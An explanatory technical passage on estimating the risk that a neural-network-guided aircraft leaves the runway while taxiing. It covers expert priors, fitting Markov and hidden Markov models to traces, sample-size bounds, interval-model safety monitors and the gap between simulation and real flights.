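One remedy is to use a set of priors. In *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023) let the prior estimate and its weight each vary over a range, and compute the lowest and highest posterior estimates. They derived this for events per unit of time, but the same weighted average applies to misreadings. Suppose experts put the misreading rate between 2% and 10%, with a weight of between 5 and 40 observations. After 1 misreading in 20 observations, the posterior mean lies between 3% and 8.3%. After 8 in 20,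 it lies between 14.7% and 34%, an interval more than three times as wide. The extra width is a sign that the experts and the data disagree.

Another remedy is to mix the expert's prior with a vague one. The data then move weight towards whichever prior predicted them better. In the tests by Zou and Liu, such a mixture was safer than a rule that either accepted a prior or rejected it outright. If the expert's Beta(2, 38) prior and a flat prior start with equal weight, 8 misreadings in 20 reduce the weight of the expert's prior to 0.006.

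| Prior | After 1 misreading in 20 | After 8 in 20 | After 800 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, Beta(2, 38) | 0.050 | 0.167 | 0.393 |
| Old network's record, Beta(100, 1,900) | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.225 |
| Set of priors | 0.030 to 0.083 | 0.147 to 0.340 | 0.393 to 0.399 |
| Half expert, half flat | 0.056 | 0.408 | 0.400 |

The expert's input loses weight in the mixture very quickly. This is right only if the 20 images are representative, which they would not be if they all came from one foggy morning. An engineer who doubts the images would do better with the set of priors.

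### Failures that nobody has seen

For catastrophic failures, the data are usually just hours of operation without one. The posterior then depends heavily on the prior, and experts can rarely justify a complete distribution. They may be able to justify a partial prior, such as "I am 90% sure that the aircraft leaves the runway at most once in 1,000 hours." Of the many distributions that fit this statement, conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

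For this statement, Zhao and colleagues' bound gives a worst-case expected rate of 0.001 + 0.039/t per hour after t hours without a departure. That is 0.0014 after 100 hours and 0.00104 after 1,000 hours. It never falls below 0.001, because the expert did not say how likely any lower rate is. An analyst who instead assumed an exponential prior, also with 90% of its probability below 0.001, would get an expected rate of 0.00008 after 10,000 hours, about a twelfth of the worst-case figure. The whole difference comes from the prior's shape, which the expert never endorsed.

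Earlier conservative Bayesian inference applied only to separate trials and gave only an upper bound. Zhao and colleagues extended it to continuous time and added a lower bound, so that it also covers desirable one-off events, such as finishing a difficult task. They demonstrated the methods on a simulated underwater robot that inspects and cleans the mooring chains of floating wind turbines. They used partial priors for catastrophic damage and successful cleaning, and sets of priors for failed cleaning attempts. The estimates went into an interval Markov model, which the robot checked before each attempt. A plan was acceptable only if the chance of catastrophic failure was at most 5% and the expected energy use did not exceed the battery's remaining charge.

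At the third of six chains, the robot had eight possible plans that involved cleaning this chain, all acceptable. It chose the one that cleaned the most chains, and the first attempt failed. Seven plans were still acceptable after the update, and five after a second failure. The third attempt succeeded. This is one simulated mission, so it illustrates how the method works but does not show how much damage it would prevent.

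The researchers also tested the estimators separately. With sets of priors, the posterior interval converged on the true rate when the experts' range included it. When the range excluded it and the prior had a large weight, the estimator needed many more observations to get close. With partial priors, the upper bound soon stopped falling if the experts' limits were high relative to the mission's length. These methods are therefore slow to correct experts who are confident but wrong.

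The estimators are also difficult to apply to taxiing because Zhao and colleagues assume that the robot's true state is observable, whereas the aircraft's true position is hidden. They suggest combining the estimators with hidden Markov models, but doing so in continuous time would first require verification methods that do not yet exist.

### Does anyone know how a network fails?

In *Comment* (2006), a response to Bedford and colleagues, Fenton and Neil say that people have too often used bias as an easy excuse for not building Bayesian models. Their main example is TRACS, a system that forecasts the reliability of military vehicles. It starts from the failure rates of similar components and adjusts them for experts' assessments of factors such as subcontractors' competence and the quality of design documents. It then updates the forecast with results from prototype tests and trials. Fenton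 and Neil report that the defence company QinetiQ uses TRACS routinely, but they give no figures for the accuracy of its forecasts. They add that elicitation records engineers' knowledge in a form that later projects can reuse.

Engineers have decades of experience with how vehicles break down, but nobody has comparable experience with a newly trained network. The two networks that Asaadi and colleagues tested behaved very differently beyond the 2 m limit, and it is hard to see how a pilot could have predicted that. Bedford and colleagues accept that an expert who lacks experience will give an uninformative or misleading prior, however good the elicitation is.

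Bedford and colleagues cite four conditions under which experience can grow: plenty of practice on similar tasks, clear outcomes, feedback on each task, and an admission that one needs to learn. A test engineer who predicted each new network's misreading rate before every test, and then saw the result, would meet these conditions. Weather forecasters work similarly. But a change of architecture or training data may make the next network too different from the last for the practice to carry over.

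This objection is mainly about the network's error rates. Pilots do know about gusts, wet tarmac and the time of day when the sun shines straight along a runway. They can say which conditions the tests must cover and how often each occurs, and both are needed to turn test results into a risk estimate. For the misreading rate itself, an engineer who can label 2,000 images should give the expert's judgement a small weight, or use a mixture. Expert judgement matters more for failures too rare to appear in any practical test. A partial prior is better for these failures because it adds nothing to what the expert was willing to say.

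## How is a Markov model fitted to recorded traces, and how many traces does it need?

If the traces record the aircraft's state at every step, an engineer can fit a Markov chain by counting. N is the number of recorded steps that began in a given state, and k is the number of those that ended in a particular next state. The estimated probability of that transition is

k / N

In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 off-centre steps ended off the runway, which gave an estimate of 0.05. If 600 of the rest ended near the centre and 350 off centre, the other two estimates are 0.6 and 0.35. These estimates are the probabilities that make the recorded traces most likely.

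Counting works badly for states with few visits. If the aircraft has been off centre only 20 times and has never left the runway, the estimated probability of leaving is zero. The usual remedy is a Dirichlet prior, which extends the beta prior to more than two outcomes. It adds an imaginary count, a, to each possible next state, so the estimate becomes

(k + a) / (N + sum of the imaginary counts)

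If the prior adds one imaginary count for each of the three outcomes, the probability of leaving estimated from those 20 visits is 1/23, or 0.043. With 50 departures in 1,000 visits, the prior has little effect, changing the estimate from 0.050 to 51/1,003, or 0.051.

In a large model, the imaginary counts can outweigh the real ones. With 1,170 states, one imaginary count for every state would have about three times the weight of 400 real visits. But an aircraft can reach only a few of those states in one step. An engineer can use the equations of motion to identify them and add imaginary counts only to those states.

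### How many visits does one probability need?

A common way to answer this is Hoeffding's bound, which *ProbTest* (2025), a paper on testing programs that use randomness, describes as not demanding many runs. To keep the error within ε, except with probability α, the number of visits must be at least

ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, this is ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400 visits to a single state. The aircraft in the invented chain spends about 13% of its time off centre, so 18,400 off-centre visits take about 140,000 recorded steps, or about 13 hours of taxiing at 0.33 s per step.

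Hoeffding's bound holds whatever the true probability is, so it is loose when that probability is small. For 50 departures in 1,000 visits, it gives an interval from 0.007 to 0.093. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the count, runs from 0.037 to 0.065. If the true probability is near 0.05, about 1,800 visits are enough for an error of 0.01.

*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) points out that verification researchers have mostly used Hoeffding's bound. In the paper, replacing it with sharper intervals and using what was known about each model's structure reduced the number of samples needed for a given precision by up to two orders of magnitude, with negligible extra computing time.

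The engineer usually wants the intervals for all of a model's transitions to be right at once. The standard method is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the intervals. For a model with 1,170 states and 5,557 transitions, Hoeffding's bound then requires about 61,600 visits to each state. This is only 3.3 times the number needed for a single probability, but the total over all states is at least 72 million steps.

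In practice, the rarest state determines how much recording is needed. *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2019) shows that the amount of data needed to learn a chain from a single long trace depends on how quickly the effect of the starting state fades and on the fraction of time the chain spends in its least visited state. If the aircraft is in some state once in 10,000 steps, collecting 18,400 visits to it takes 184 million steps, or nearly two years of continuous taxiing.

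### From transition errors to risk

An error of 0.01 in one transition probability can cause a much larger error in the assurance measure. In the invented chain, the risk of leaving the runway within 100 steps was about 0.49. If the chance of leaving from off centre is estimated as 0.04 instead of 0.05, with the difference added to the chance of staying off centre, the calculated 100-step risk falls to 0.42. If the estimate is 0.06, the calculated risk rises to 0.55.

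The effect is worst for transitions that never appear in the traces. Suppose the aircraft has been off centre 400 times and has never left the runway. If the probability of leaving the runway were 0.0075 per visit to the off-centre state, such a record would still occur about 5% of the time, so the data cannot rule out that probability at the 95% level. At that rate, the probability of leaving the runway at least once in 200 further visits is 1 − 0.9925²⁰⁰, or about 0.78.

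| Estimate after 400 visits without a departure | Probability per visit | Risk over 200 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 0 | 0 |
| One imaginary count for each of three outcomes | 0.0025 | 0.39 |
| Exact 95% upper bound | 0.0075 | 0.78 |
| Hoeffding's 95% upper bound | 0.061 | nearly 1 |

The same 400 visits could therefore have come from a safe aircraft or from one that will probably leave the runway. A model checker given the raw count will report zero risk without indicating how little data supports that result. As a rule of thumb, if an event has not occurred in n visits, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. Showing that the probability is below 0.0001 therefore takes about 30,000 visits without the aircraft leaving the runway.

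### When nobody knows the states

Counting transitions requires a list of states. If the engineer has only a log of observations, a state-merging algorithm can produce a candidate list from it. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) adapts ALERGIA, an earlier state-merging algorithm, to systems that receive inputs.

1. The algorithm arranges the traces in a tree. Traces that begin in the same way share a branch, and the tree records how many traces took each branch.
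2. It compares pairs of nodes that end in the same observation. Two nodes are compatible if what followed them, at the next step and at every later step, differed in frequency by no more than a statistical bound allows.
3. It merges compatible nodes, along with the branches that follow them, until no compatible pairs remain.
4. It divides the counts by the visits, as before.

Merging can recover the memory that the invented chain lacks. Suppose an aircraft that has been off centre for one step leaves the runway in the next step with probability 0.02, and one that has been off centre for two steps leaves with probability 0.12. These histories should be separate states. Whether the algorithm separates them depends on the amount of data. Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019), in *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, use a test that allows a difference of

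(√(1/n₁) + √(1/n₂)) × √(½ ln(2/α))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples. With 400 and 100 examples and α = 0.05, the allowed difference is 0.20. The observed difference is only 0.10, so the algorithm merges the histories and gives both a risk of 0.04. With 4,000 and 1,000 examples, the allowed difference is 0.064, and they stay separate. With too little data, the algorithm therefore produces a model that is too simple, and here it understates the risk for the aircraft in greater danger.

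Some algorithms set the strictness of the test by looking for the peak of a score that rewards fit and penalises extra states, assuming there is only one peak. In *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016) found that the score can fluctuate as the strictness changes. They instead used a genetic algorithm to search for good ways of merging states, which gave more accurate models in the same time for most systems.

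An engineer who can run the system at will can choose which traces to collect. The algorithm of Tappler and colleagues repeats rarely seen traces and looks for behaviour that is impossible under its current model. It produced more accurate models than Mao and colleagues' algorithm from about the same amount of data.

### When the traces show only noisy observations

Sometimes the engineer knows the states but the traces do not record them. Logs from real taxiing, for example, might contain the network's reports but no independent measurement of position. The standard method for fitting a hidden Markov model to such data is the Baum–Welch algorithm. It starts from a guess at all the probabilities, uses them to work out how likely each state was at each moment, and counts each moment as a fraction of a visit to each state. In the earlier example, a report of "off centre" gave a posterior of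 0.64 that the aircraft really was off centre. Baum–Welch would count that moment as 0.64 of a visit to off centre and 0.36 of a visit to near the centre, after adjusting both fractions for the later reports. It then divides the fractional counts to get new probabilities, and repeats the process until the probabilities stop changing.

Each round makes the recorded observations at least as likely as before, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than those near it and still not the best overall. The result therefore depends on the first guess. A transition whose probability starts at zero stays at zero, because it never receives a fraction of a count. If two hidden states start with identical probabilities, they remain identical. Engineers usually run the algorithm from several starting points and keep the best result, though this doesn't guarantee finding the best solution.

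A simulator avoids the difficulty because it can record the true position alongside the network's report. The state is then hidden only when the aircraft is operating, so the engineer can count the transitions and the reports in each state in simulation.

### A monitor built from interval hidden Markov models

In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learned Markov models from simulated runs with recorded states. They criticise methods based on Baum–Welch as highly sensitive to the priors used in training. Their monitor uses a sequence of observations to estimate the risk of a safety violation within a set number of steps, and raises an alarm if the estimated risk exceeds a threshold. In one example, an aircraft is landing while vehicles move across the runway, and the monitor receives only the vehicles' apparent positions.

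The monitor uses an interval hidden Markov model, whose bounds contain many ordinary hidden Markov models. For each sequence of observations, the monitor reports the highest risk under any of these models. If the true model is among them, the monitor never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor that knows the true probabilities. Skurka and colleagues proved that this calculation takes polynomial time.

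All intervals start out almost as wide as possible, from a small number to one minus that number. Each also has a strength, the number of observations it counts as being based on. When N new visits to a state include k of a given transition, each bound changes by the rule

new bound = (n × old bound + k) / (n + N)

where n is the strength. This is the same weighted average as in Zhao and colleagues' sets of priors. The strength itself is a range. The rule uses its upper end if the new frequencies fall inside the existing intervals, and its lower end if they do not, so surprising data have more influence. Both ends then increase by N.

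Suppose an interval starts at 0.01 to 0.99 with a strength of 10. If 50 of 1,000 visits end off the runway, it narrows to between 0.050 and 0.059. The exact 95% confidence interval for the same data is 0.037 to 0.065, nearly three times as wide. As long as new data agree with the interval, its width shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, while sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the interval can become narrower than the data justify. The starting strength also affects the bounds on unseen transitions. After 400 visits without a departure, the upper bound is 0.024 with a strength of 10 and 0.0025 with a strength of 1.

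Meggendorfer and colleagues object to the method for a related reason: it rules out a guarantee that the result is within a stated error with a stated probability. Skurka and colleagues prove that the intervals converge to the true probabilities as the number of samples goes to infinity, but this is weaker than a guarantee for a finite sample.

The procedure also directs sampling towards poorly known states, because ordinary sampling would spend most of its time in well-known ones. For each test sequence, it calculates the lowest and highest risk that the intervals permit. If the gap is too wide, it draws states that the system might have been in during that sequence, starts new simulations from them, and updates the intervals. It stops when the average gap falls below a chosen threshold. The procedure requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state, so it would not work with a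 real aircraft.

Skurka and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks, all known Markov models, so that they could compute the ideal monitor's answers for comparison.

| Benchmark | States | Transitions | Steps observed | Steps predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snakes and ladders | 101 | 502 | 15 | 5 |
| Two robots, smaller | 1,001 | 3,878 | 10 | 20 |
| Two robots, larger | 2,161 | 8,667 | 12 | 20 |
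| Landing aircraft, smaller | 1,170 | 5,557 | 15 | 25 |
| Landing aircraft, larger | 10,760 | 56,577 | 125 | 35 |
| Landing aircraft, larger, with a more detailed noise model | 21,520 | 152,170 | 125 | 35 |

In the smaller robot benchmark, a hidden Markov model fitted by plain counting underestimated the risk on almost half of the test sequences, as one would expect from an estimator equally likely to err in either direction. The interval model almost always overestimated the risk. Most of the plain model's underestimates were small, so Skurka and colleagues built another test with regions that sampling seldom reaches. There, the plain model assigned a low risk to some high-risk sequences, which is the same problem as with the 400 visits. The interval model had wide intervals in those regions and overestimated the risk.

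They also compared the monitor with two that predict risk directly from the observations, without a Markov model. One was a regression, and the other was a neural network combined with conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to adjust a predictor's stated uncertainty. Both received as many samples as the interval model had used by the end of training, and both were less accurate than the monitor. The comparison is not a very strong test of such methods, since the neural network method was designed for systems whose motion is not random.

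On the larger robot benchmark, the interval model took about 110 seconds to learn with directed sampling and 220 without it, while plain counting took 9. Each risk estimate took 20 milliseconds with the interval model and 1.8 with the plain model. Even 20 milliseconds is fast enough for a taxiing aircraft that takes an image every third of a second. Directed sampling brought the monitor much closer to the ideal one when Skurka and colleagues hid some of the state variables in the larger robot benchmark, but it made little difference on the smaller landing benchmark.

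### Coarse states and large models

The method assumes the engineer already knows the states and the possible transitions. Skurka and colleagues suggest using domain knowledge, such as Newtonian physics, to find the transitions. They tested the effect of an incomplete list of states by withholding some variables from the learner in four benchmarks. In the snakes-and-ladders game, the interval model then underestimated the risk on many sequences, though on fewer than the plain model did.

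More data would not necessarily fix this. Behavior can vary within a coarse state, as it can within a wide grid cell, and the learned intervals account for limited data but not for that variation. The proof of convergence does not apply to the coarse models.

No method worked well on the largest benchmarks. The full version of the largest one did not finish within 12 hours. On its coarse version and on the other large landing benchmark, all the learned monitors were far from the ideal one. Skurka and colleagues suspect that they stopped training too early and that violations were too rare in these models. The interval model's errors were still conservative.

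These results are good evidence for intervals when the model has the right states and at most a few thousand of them. They provide little evidence about whether so few states can describe a real taxiing aircraft, because every benchmark was already a Markov model.

### Why not just count the failures?

An engineer who only wants the risk of leaving the runway could skip the model, run the system many times, and count the failures. Researchers call this statistical model checking, although the name also covers methods that do fit a model. Direct counting needs no list of states and no Markov assumption. With 18,400 independent runs of 100 steps each, the estimated 100-step risk is within 0.01 of the true value with 95% confidence.

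A fair comparison of direct counting and the fitted chain uses the same data for both. The 140,000 steps that yielded 18,400 off-centre visits make up 1,400 runs of 100 steps. By Hoeffding's bound, direct counting over those runs estimates the risk to within about 0.036. The fitted chain can only place it between 0.42 and 0.55, even if its other probabilities are exactly right. With a sharper method of computing the intervals, the two are similarly precise, with a margin of error of about 0.03 for direct counting and 0.02 for the chain. On a problem this simple, there is little reason to prefer the chain, because its estimate also depends on having the right states.

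In 2016, Wang and colleagues compared two state-merging methods with direct counting, giving each the same amount of time, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes, on standard benchmark models and randomly generated ones. Direct counting was significantly more accurate. The learned models did well when the true system had few states, for instance eight, but some were far off for larger systems. For some systems, their accuracy also went up and down as the data grew, so it would have been hard to know when to stop collecting data. In one benchmark, where computers elect a leader in rounds, the true probability jumped as the number of rounds increased, while the learned model's estimate changed smoothly.

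The comparison put the learned models at a disadvantage in two ways. The learning algorithms had to infer the states, which is harder than counting transitions between known states. The limit was also on time, so the algorithms' computation counted against them, while simulated runs took little time. Runs on a real aircraft would cost more than the computation.

Direct counting was also impossible for some of the systems. Wang and colleagues could not restart a water-treatment plant thousands of times, so they learned models from one long record. When tested on another day's data from three of the plant's sensors, the models assigned an average probability of at least 0.97 to the actual next reading. But these readings were easy to predict because they changed slowly and smoothly.

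Later work strengthens the case for models, though it doesn't repeat the equal-time comparison. Meggendorfer and colleagues say that direct methods work well for properties with a fixed time limit, such as staying on the runway for 100 steps. For properties without one, such as never leaving the runway, one direct method needs an "astronomical number of samples", and another needs to know how fast the chain settles down, which is as hard to compute as the answer. Methods that fit a model have handled systems with tens of thousands of transitions. Skurka and colleagues' results also favour a model for monitoring during operation, because monitoring has to assess one aircraft after a particular sequence of reports, and a long sequence may never have occurred before.

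In *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016) add that direct counting does not explain why a property holds and must be redone for each new property. With a fitted model, an engineer can change the limit from 2 m to 1.5 m and recompute the risk without running the system again, provided the states have a boundary at 1.5 m.

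A model can save the most work when failures are rare, but only with the right kind of sampling. In one benchmark of Wang and colleagues, failures were so rare that the learned models gave them a probability of zero, and direct counting was also ineffective. Neither method had anything to count, because ordinary runs seldom reach the states where such failures begin.

Suppose instead that a runway departure takes three mishaps in a row, each with probability 0.01 once the previous one has happened, so the risk is one in a million. Direct counting needs about 10 million runs to record ten departures, which gives a standard error of about 32% of the risk. If a simulator can start in any state, 3,000 short runs from each of the three stages produce about 30 mishaps per stage. Multiplying the three estimated probabilities gives the same relative error from 9,000 runs. This method relies on the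 next mishap being equally likely however the aircraft reached that stage. If aircraft that drift there are usually turning outwards, but the simulator starts them pointing straight ahead, the product will be too low.

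## Can traces from a simulator stand in for flights?

A simulator can start a run from any position, heading and time of day and repeat it thousands of times, which no real aircraft can do. But a model fitted to simulated traces describes the simulated aircraft, so any difference between that aircraft and the real one (the simulator-to-reality gap) carries over into the model.

### Cost, danger and the true state

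Simulated images are quick to produce. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) rendered about 110,000 images of runway approaches with five programs. Each program took 15 to 40 hours on ordinary hardware, and labelling its images took a few more minutes. Complete runs are slower because each image depends on how the aircraft responded to the last one. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann (2024) tested a taxiing network in the X-Plane flight simulator, where each trip down the runway took about three minutes. At that speed, the 18,400 runs that Hoeffding's bound requires would take one computer about 38 days.

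Real flights cost far more than simulated ones. The developers of ACAS Xa, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision, flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). For safety, they flew only encounters in which the aircraft could stay safely apart throughout. Real traces are therefore scarcest for the conditions that matter most to a risk estimate, which for taxiing are the steps near the runway's edge.

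The true states that a simulator records also serve as labels for its images. *Synthetic-to-Real ViT-Based Pose Estimation of a Noncooperative UAV* (2026), a study of drones, calls labels "cheap and exact in simulation but costly to obtain at scale on hardware", but they are exact only relative to the simulator's own map. Bougacha and colleagues found that published runway coordinates were usually a few metres away from the corners that a program drew, and that the offsets differed between programs, so they had to calibrate each program separately. Without calibration, the position labels would be useless for checking a 2 m limit.

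### A tracker that failed after lunch

SYSAI, He and Schumann's software, uses the results so far to choose each new test and concentrates on the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. This maps the boundary with few runs. But the share of these runs that fail is not the probability of failure in service, because the tests cluster near the boundary.

The clearest result was that the tracker's performance varied with the time of day. The network's training images all came from 9 am. With a limit of 40 feet from the centreline, the tracker did satisfactorily in the morning and better around noon, but its success rate dropped after 2 pm. By then the aircraft was casting a shadow on the runway in view of the camera, and the tracker effectively stopped working. He and Schumann's resulting operating rule allows tracking only between 9 am and 2:30 pm, which still includes the first half hour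 of the drop.

They also blocked parts of the image, as dirt on the lens would. One network did very well overall but failed when the dirt was in certain places. A second did worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt. Their monitor therefore switches to the second network when it detects dirt in one of those places.

A real aircraft also casts a shadow, so the warning about afternoons probably holds outside the simulator, but the success rates may not. These results all come from X-Plane, and Asaadi and colleagues' error rates for taxiing are from a flight simulator too, so neither set of results measures the difference between a simulator and a real aircraft.

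### Why 10,000 frames may be worth only 50

At one image every 0.33 s, 55 minutes of taxiing produces 10,000 frames. Successive frames show almost the same scene, so the network makes almost the same error in each. Suppose the correlation between the errors in successive frames is ρ, and that it falls to ρ² for frames two steps apart, ρ³ for three, and so on. If σ² is the variance of a single error, the variance of the mean over n frames is then approximately

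(σ²/n) × (1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + …) = (σ²/n) × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

If the n frames were independent, the variance of their mean would be σ²/n. Because they are correlated, they give about as much information about the mean as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent frames.

| Correlation between successive frames | Independent frames that 10,000 are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 3,333 |
| 0.9 | 526 |
| 0.99 | 50 |
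| 0.999 | 5 |

If the network misreads 500 of the 10,000 frames, an engineer who treats the frames as independent will report an error rate of 5%, give or take 0.4 percentage points. If the correlation between successive frames is 0.99, the margin is about 6 points. A faster camera does not help, because doubling the frame rate raises that correlation to about 0.995, and the 20,000 frames still provide only as much information about the error rate as 50 independent frames would.

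Counting transitions avoids this problem if the process is a Markov chain. But if a shadow causes errors for a minute and the model's state leaves out the shadow, visits to the same state during that minute are not independent. The usual sample-size bounds are then too low.

Some causes of error, such as the weather or the condition of the runway's paint, last for the whole run. If they account for a tenth of the variance, a single run of any length gives no more information than ten independent frames. If the remaining errors have a correlation of 0.99 between consecutive frames, one run of 10,000 frames gives less information than nine independent frames. Ten runs of 1,000 frames each, on different days and runways, give about as much as 38.

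The same dependence can spoil a test set. If an engineer assigns frames to training and testing at random, near-copies of the training images end up in the test set. Bougacha and colleagues avoided this by reserving about half of their airports for testing. They also drew each aircraft position at random, which is easy in a simulator but impractical in flight. But images from independent draws still share the simulator's textures and lighting, and any errors these cause.

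### Models fitted to recorded flights

Aviation has used models fitted to real flights for decades. An encounter model gives probabilities for how aircraft move when they come close to each other, and engineers use it to test collision avoidance systems. *Uncorrelated Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Weinert, Harkleroad and colleagues, 2013) describes one such model from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The researchers collected reports from 229 radars during one week in each of March, June, September and December 2010. After cleaning the data, they had about 2.3 million tracks and more than 295,000 flight hours. All the aircraft transmitted transponder code 1200, which in the United States generally means the pilot is flying by sight without help from air traffic control.

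The model has seven variables: geographic location, airspace class, altitude layer, airspeed, acceleration, turn rate and vertical rate. A Bayesian network draws their starting values. A dynamic Bayesian network then updates the last three every second, and the airspeed, heading and altitude follow from them. The researchers chose the dependencies between variables by scoring candidate networks against the data. These dependencies matter because a model that drew turn rate and vertical rate separately would produce too many aircraft that climb steeply and turn sharply at the same time.

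Recorded flights need a lot of cleaning. Radars sometimes lose an aircraft or confuse it with another. In one track, the software would have filled a gap of more than 600 seconds with about 50 nautical miles of invented flight. Weinert and colleagues split tracks at such gaps and at implausible jumps in speed. The radars also detected each aircraft only once every 5 to 12 seconds, so the researchers smoothed the tracks and interpolated between the points. Although the flights were real, the model's one-second transitions are therefore partly a product of the smoothing.

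To test a collision avoidance system, engineers draw encounters from the model, simulate each one with and without the system, and compare how often the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. According to Katz, Moss and colleagues, earlier simulations of this kind estimated that TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS Xa, cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots follow its advice. Because near misses are so rare, engineers often sample dangerous encounters more heavily and reweight the results.

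Flight tests were still necessary, even though the radar tracks supplied realistic traffic and the simulator supplied dangerous encounters. A nine-month trial of ACAS Xa on flights across the United States showed that its traffic alerts and tracking algorithms needed changes. An earlier trial of TCAS had uncovered several surveillance problems. The developers also used the 279 scripted encounters to update and validate the simulation tools. These findings are good evidence against relying on simulation alone, even when the traffic model comes from a very large set of real flights.

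### What to do without tracks

Radar gives poor data on aircraft without transponders, so Weinert and colleagues used the code-1200 aircraft as stand-ins. An earlier comparison with radar tracks of aircraft without transponders supported this substitution for conventional aircraft, but not for most gliders, balloons and ultralights. For these and for airships, Edwards (2009) built nine models from more than 96,000 tracks taken from GPS recordings that people had posted online.

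*Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (Underhill and Weinert, 2021) tests how far one kind of aircraft can stand in for another. Underhill and Weinert generated a million three-minute tracks from each of several models and measured how often the values fell in the same bins. The general code-1200 model and a helicopter model overlapped by 88% for acceleration, 93% for vertical rate and 95% for turn rate over the course of a track. They overlapped by only 50% for the starting combination of altitude and speed, because helicopters fly lower and slower. The general model therefore represents helicopters' manoeuvres better than their altitudes and speeds.

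Air taxis were not yet in service when Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019) modelled their landings in *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences*, so there were no flight tracks to learn from. Their method shows an expert two sets of simulated landings and asks which looks more realistic. It uses the answers to adjust the penalties for acceleration, jerk and speed near the ground that shape the simulated paths. In tests where a computer with known preferences gave all the answers, about 40 comparisons, or 15 minutes of an expert's time, were enough. The method still worked when 20% of the answers were wrong, but not when 30% were. These tests show that the method can recover an expert's preferences, but not that those preferences match how air taxis will fly.

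### Measuring the gap and correcting for it

Bougacha and colleagues' comparison of simulators gives some idea of how sensitive a network is to the way a program renders a scene. They rendered the same approaches in X-Plane, Microsoft's Flight Simulator and three virtual globes, and trained eleven runway detectors on different mixtures of the images. The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others. The one trained on all five sources had the best average performance. He and Schumann's tracker performs a different task, but these results are a reason for caution about any error rate measured only in X-Plane. The comparison did not cover bad weather, because some of the programs cannot simulate it.

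A network trained on synthetic images can work well on real scenes. In *CNN-Based Camera Pose Estimation and Localisation of Scan Images* (2025), a network for aircraft inspection estimated a camera's position relative to an Airbus A320. After fine-tuning on synthetic images alone, its typical errors on real scenes were below 0.24 m and 2 degrees. Fine-tuning on 36 real images instead gave errors of 0.50 m and about 7 degrees, although that test used only nine images. Many varied synthetic images may therefore train a network better than a few real ones, but engineers still need real images to check whether they have.

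An engineer with a few real runs and many simulated ones might be tempted to pool them. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) warns that mixing the two "is bound to fail" when the simulated transitions are severely biased. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, instead use the real runs to measure the simulator's bias. They repeat each real trial in the simulator under matching conditions and calculate

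estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired trials

Suppose an aircraft stays within 2 m of the centreline in 96% of 2,000 simulated runs. In 60 runs carried out both ways, it succeeds 57 times in the simulator and 54 times on the runway. The correction is (54 − 57)/60 = −0.05, which lowers the estimate from 96% to 91%.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on robot arms that pick up household objects. With 60 paired trials and 700 further simulations, the 90% confidence interval for the average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. By their measure of trials saved, matching the narrower interval with real trials alone would have taken over 25% more effort. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. In a second test it was 0.59, and the saving was just over 20%. In a third it was about −0.05, and the simulations did not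 help.

This pattern is expected because, if real and simulated scores vary equally, their difference varies less than the real scores only when the correlation is above 0.5. More simulation cannot overcome this limit. In one check with up to 50,000 simulated trials, the interval had stopped narrowing by about 5,000. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) likewise criticizes bias-correction methods in general because abundant simulation does not improve real-world estimates proportionally.

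For taxiing, a trial would have to be a whole run, because the guarantee assumes independent trials. It also assumes that the real and simulated conditions come from the same distribution. The robot experiments met this second assumption only approximately, since many of the simulated objects came from a separate collection. Rare failures are a bigger problem. If 60 paired runs contain no failures of either kind, the correction is zero, but the simulator could still be missing a failure that occurs in up to 5% of real runs.

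### What aviation authorities require

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first usable guidance for machine-learning applications in 2021, limited to the lowest level of autonomy. He and Schumann list the objectives relevant to their tracker. An applicant should identify and record the range of inputs and the operating conditions that determine the choice of training, validation and test data. The applicant should also check that the labels are correct, give quantifiable guarantees of how well the network generalises, and evaluate it on the test data. A network meant to work all day but trained only on images from 9 am would have trouble meeting the first objective.

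ACAS Xa's approval by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows how simulation and flights can work together. Its designers regularly presented simulation results to the committees of regulators, manufacturers, pilots and controllers that agreed the performance standards on which the FAA based its approval. The flight tests supplied evidence on the simulation tools and the system's behaviour in ordinary operations. But ACAS Xa chooses its advice from a table of numbers that anyone can inspect, and it does not interpret camera images. Katz and colleagues expect that certifying systems with neural networks will require new regulatory processes that consider the broader system in which the network operates.

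## How does a model with expert-drawn structure and fitted probabilities work?

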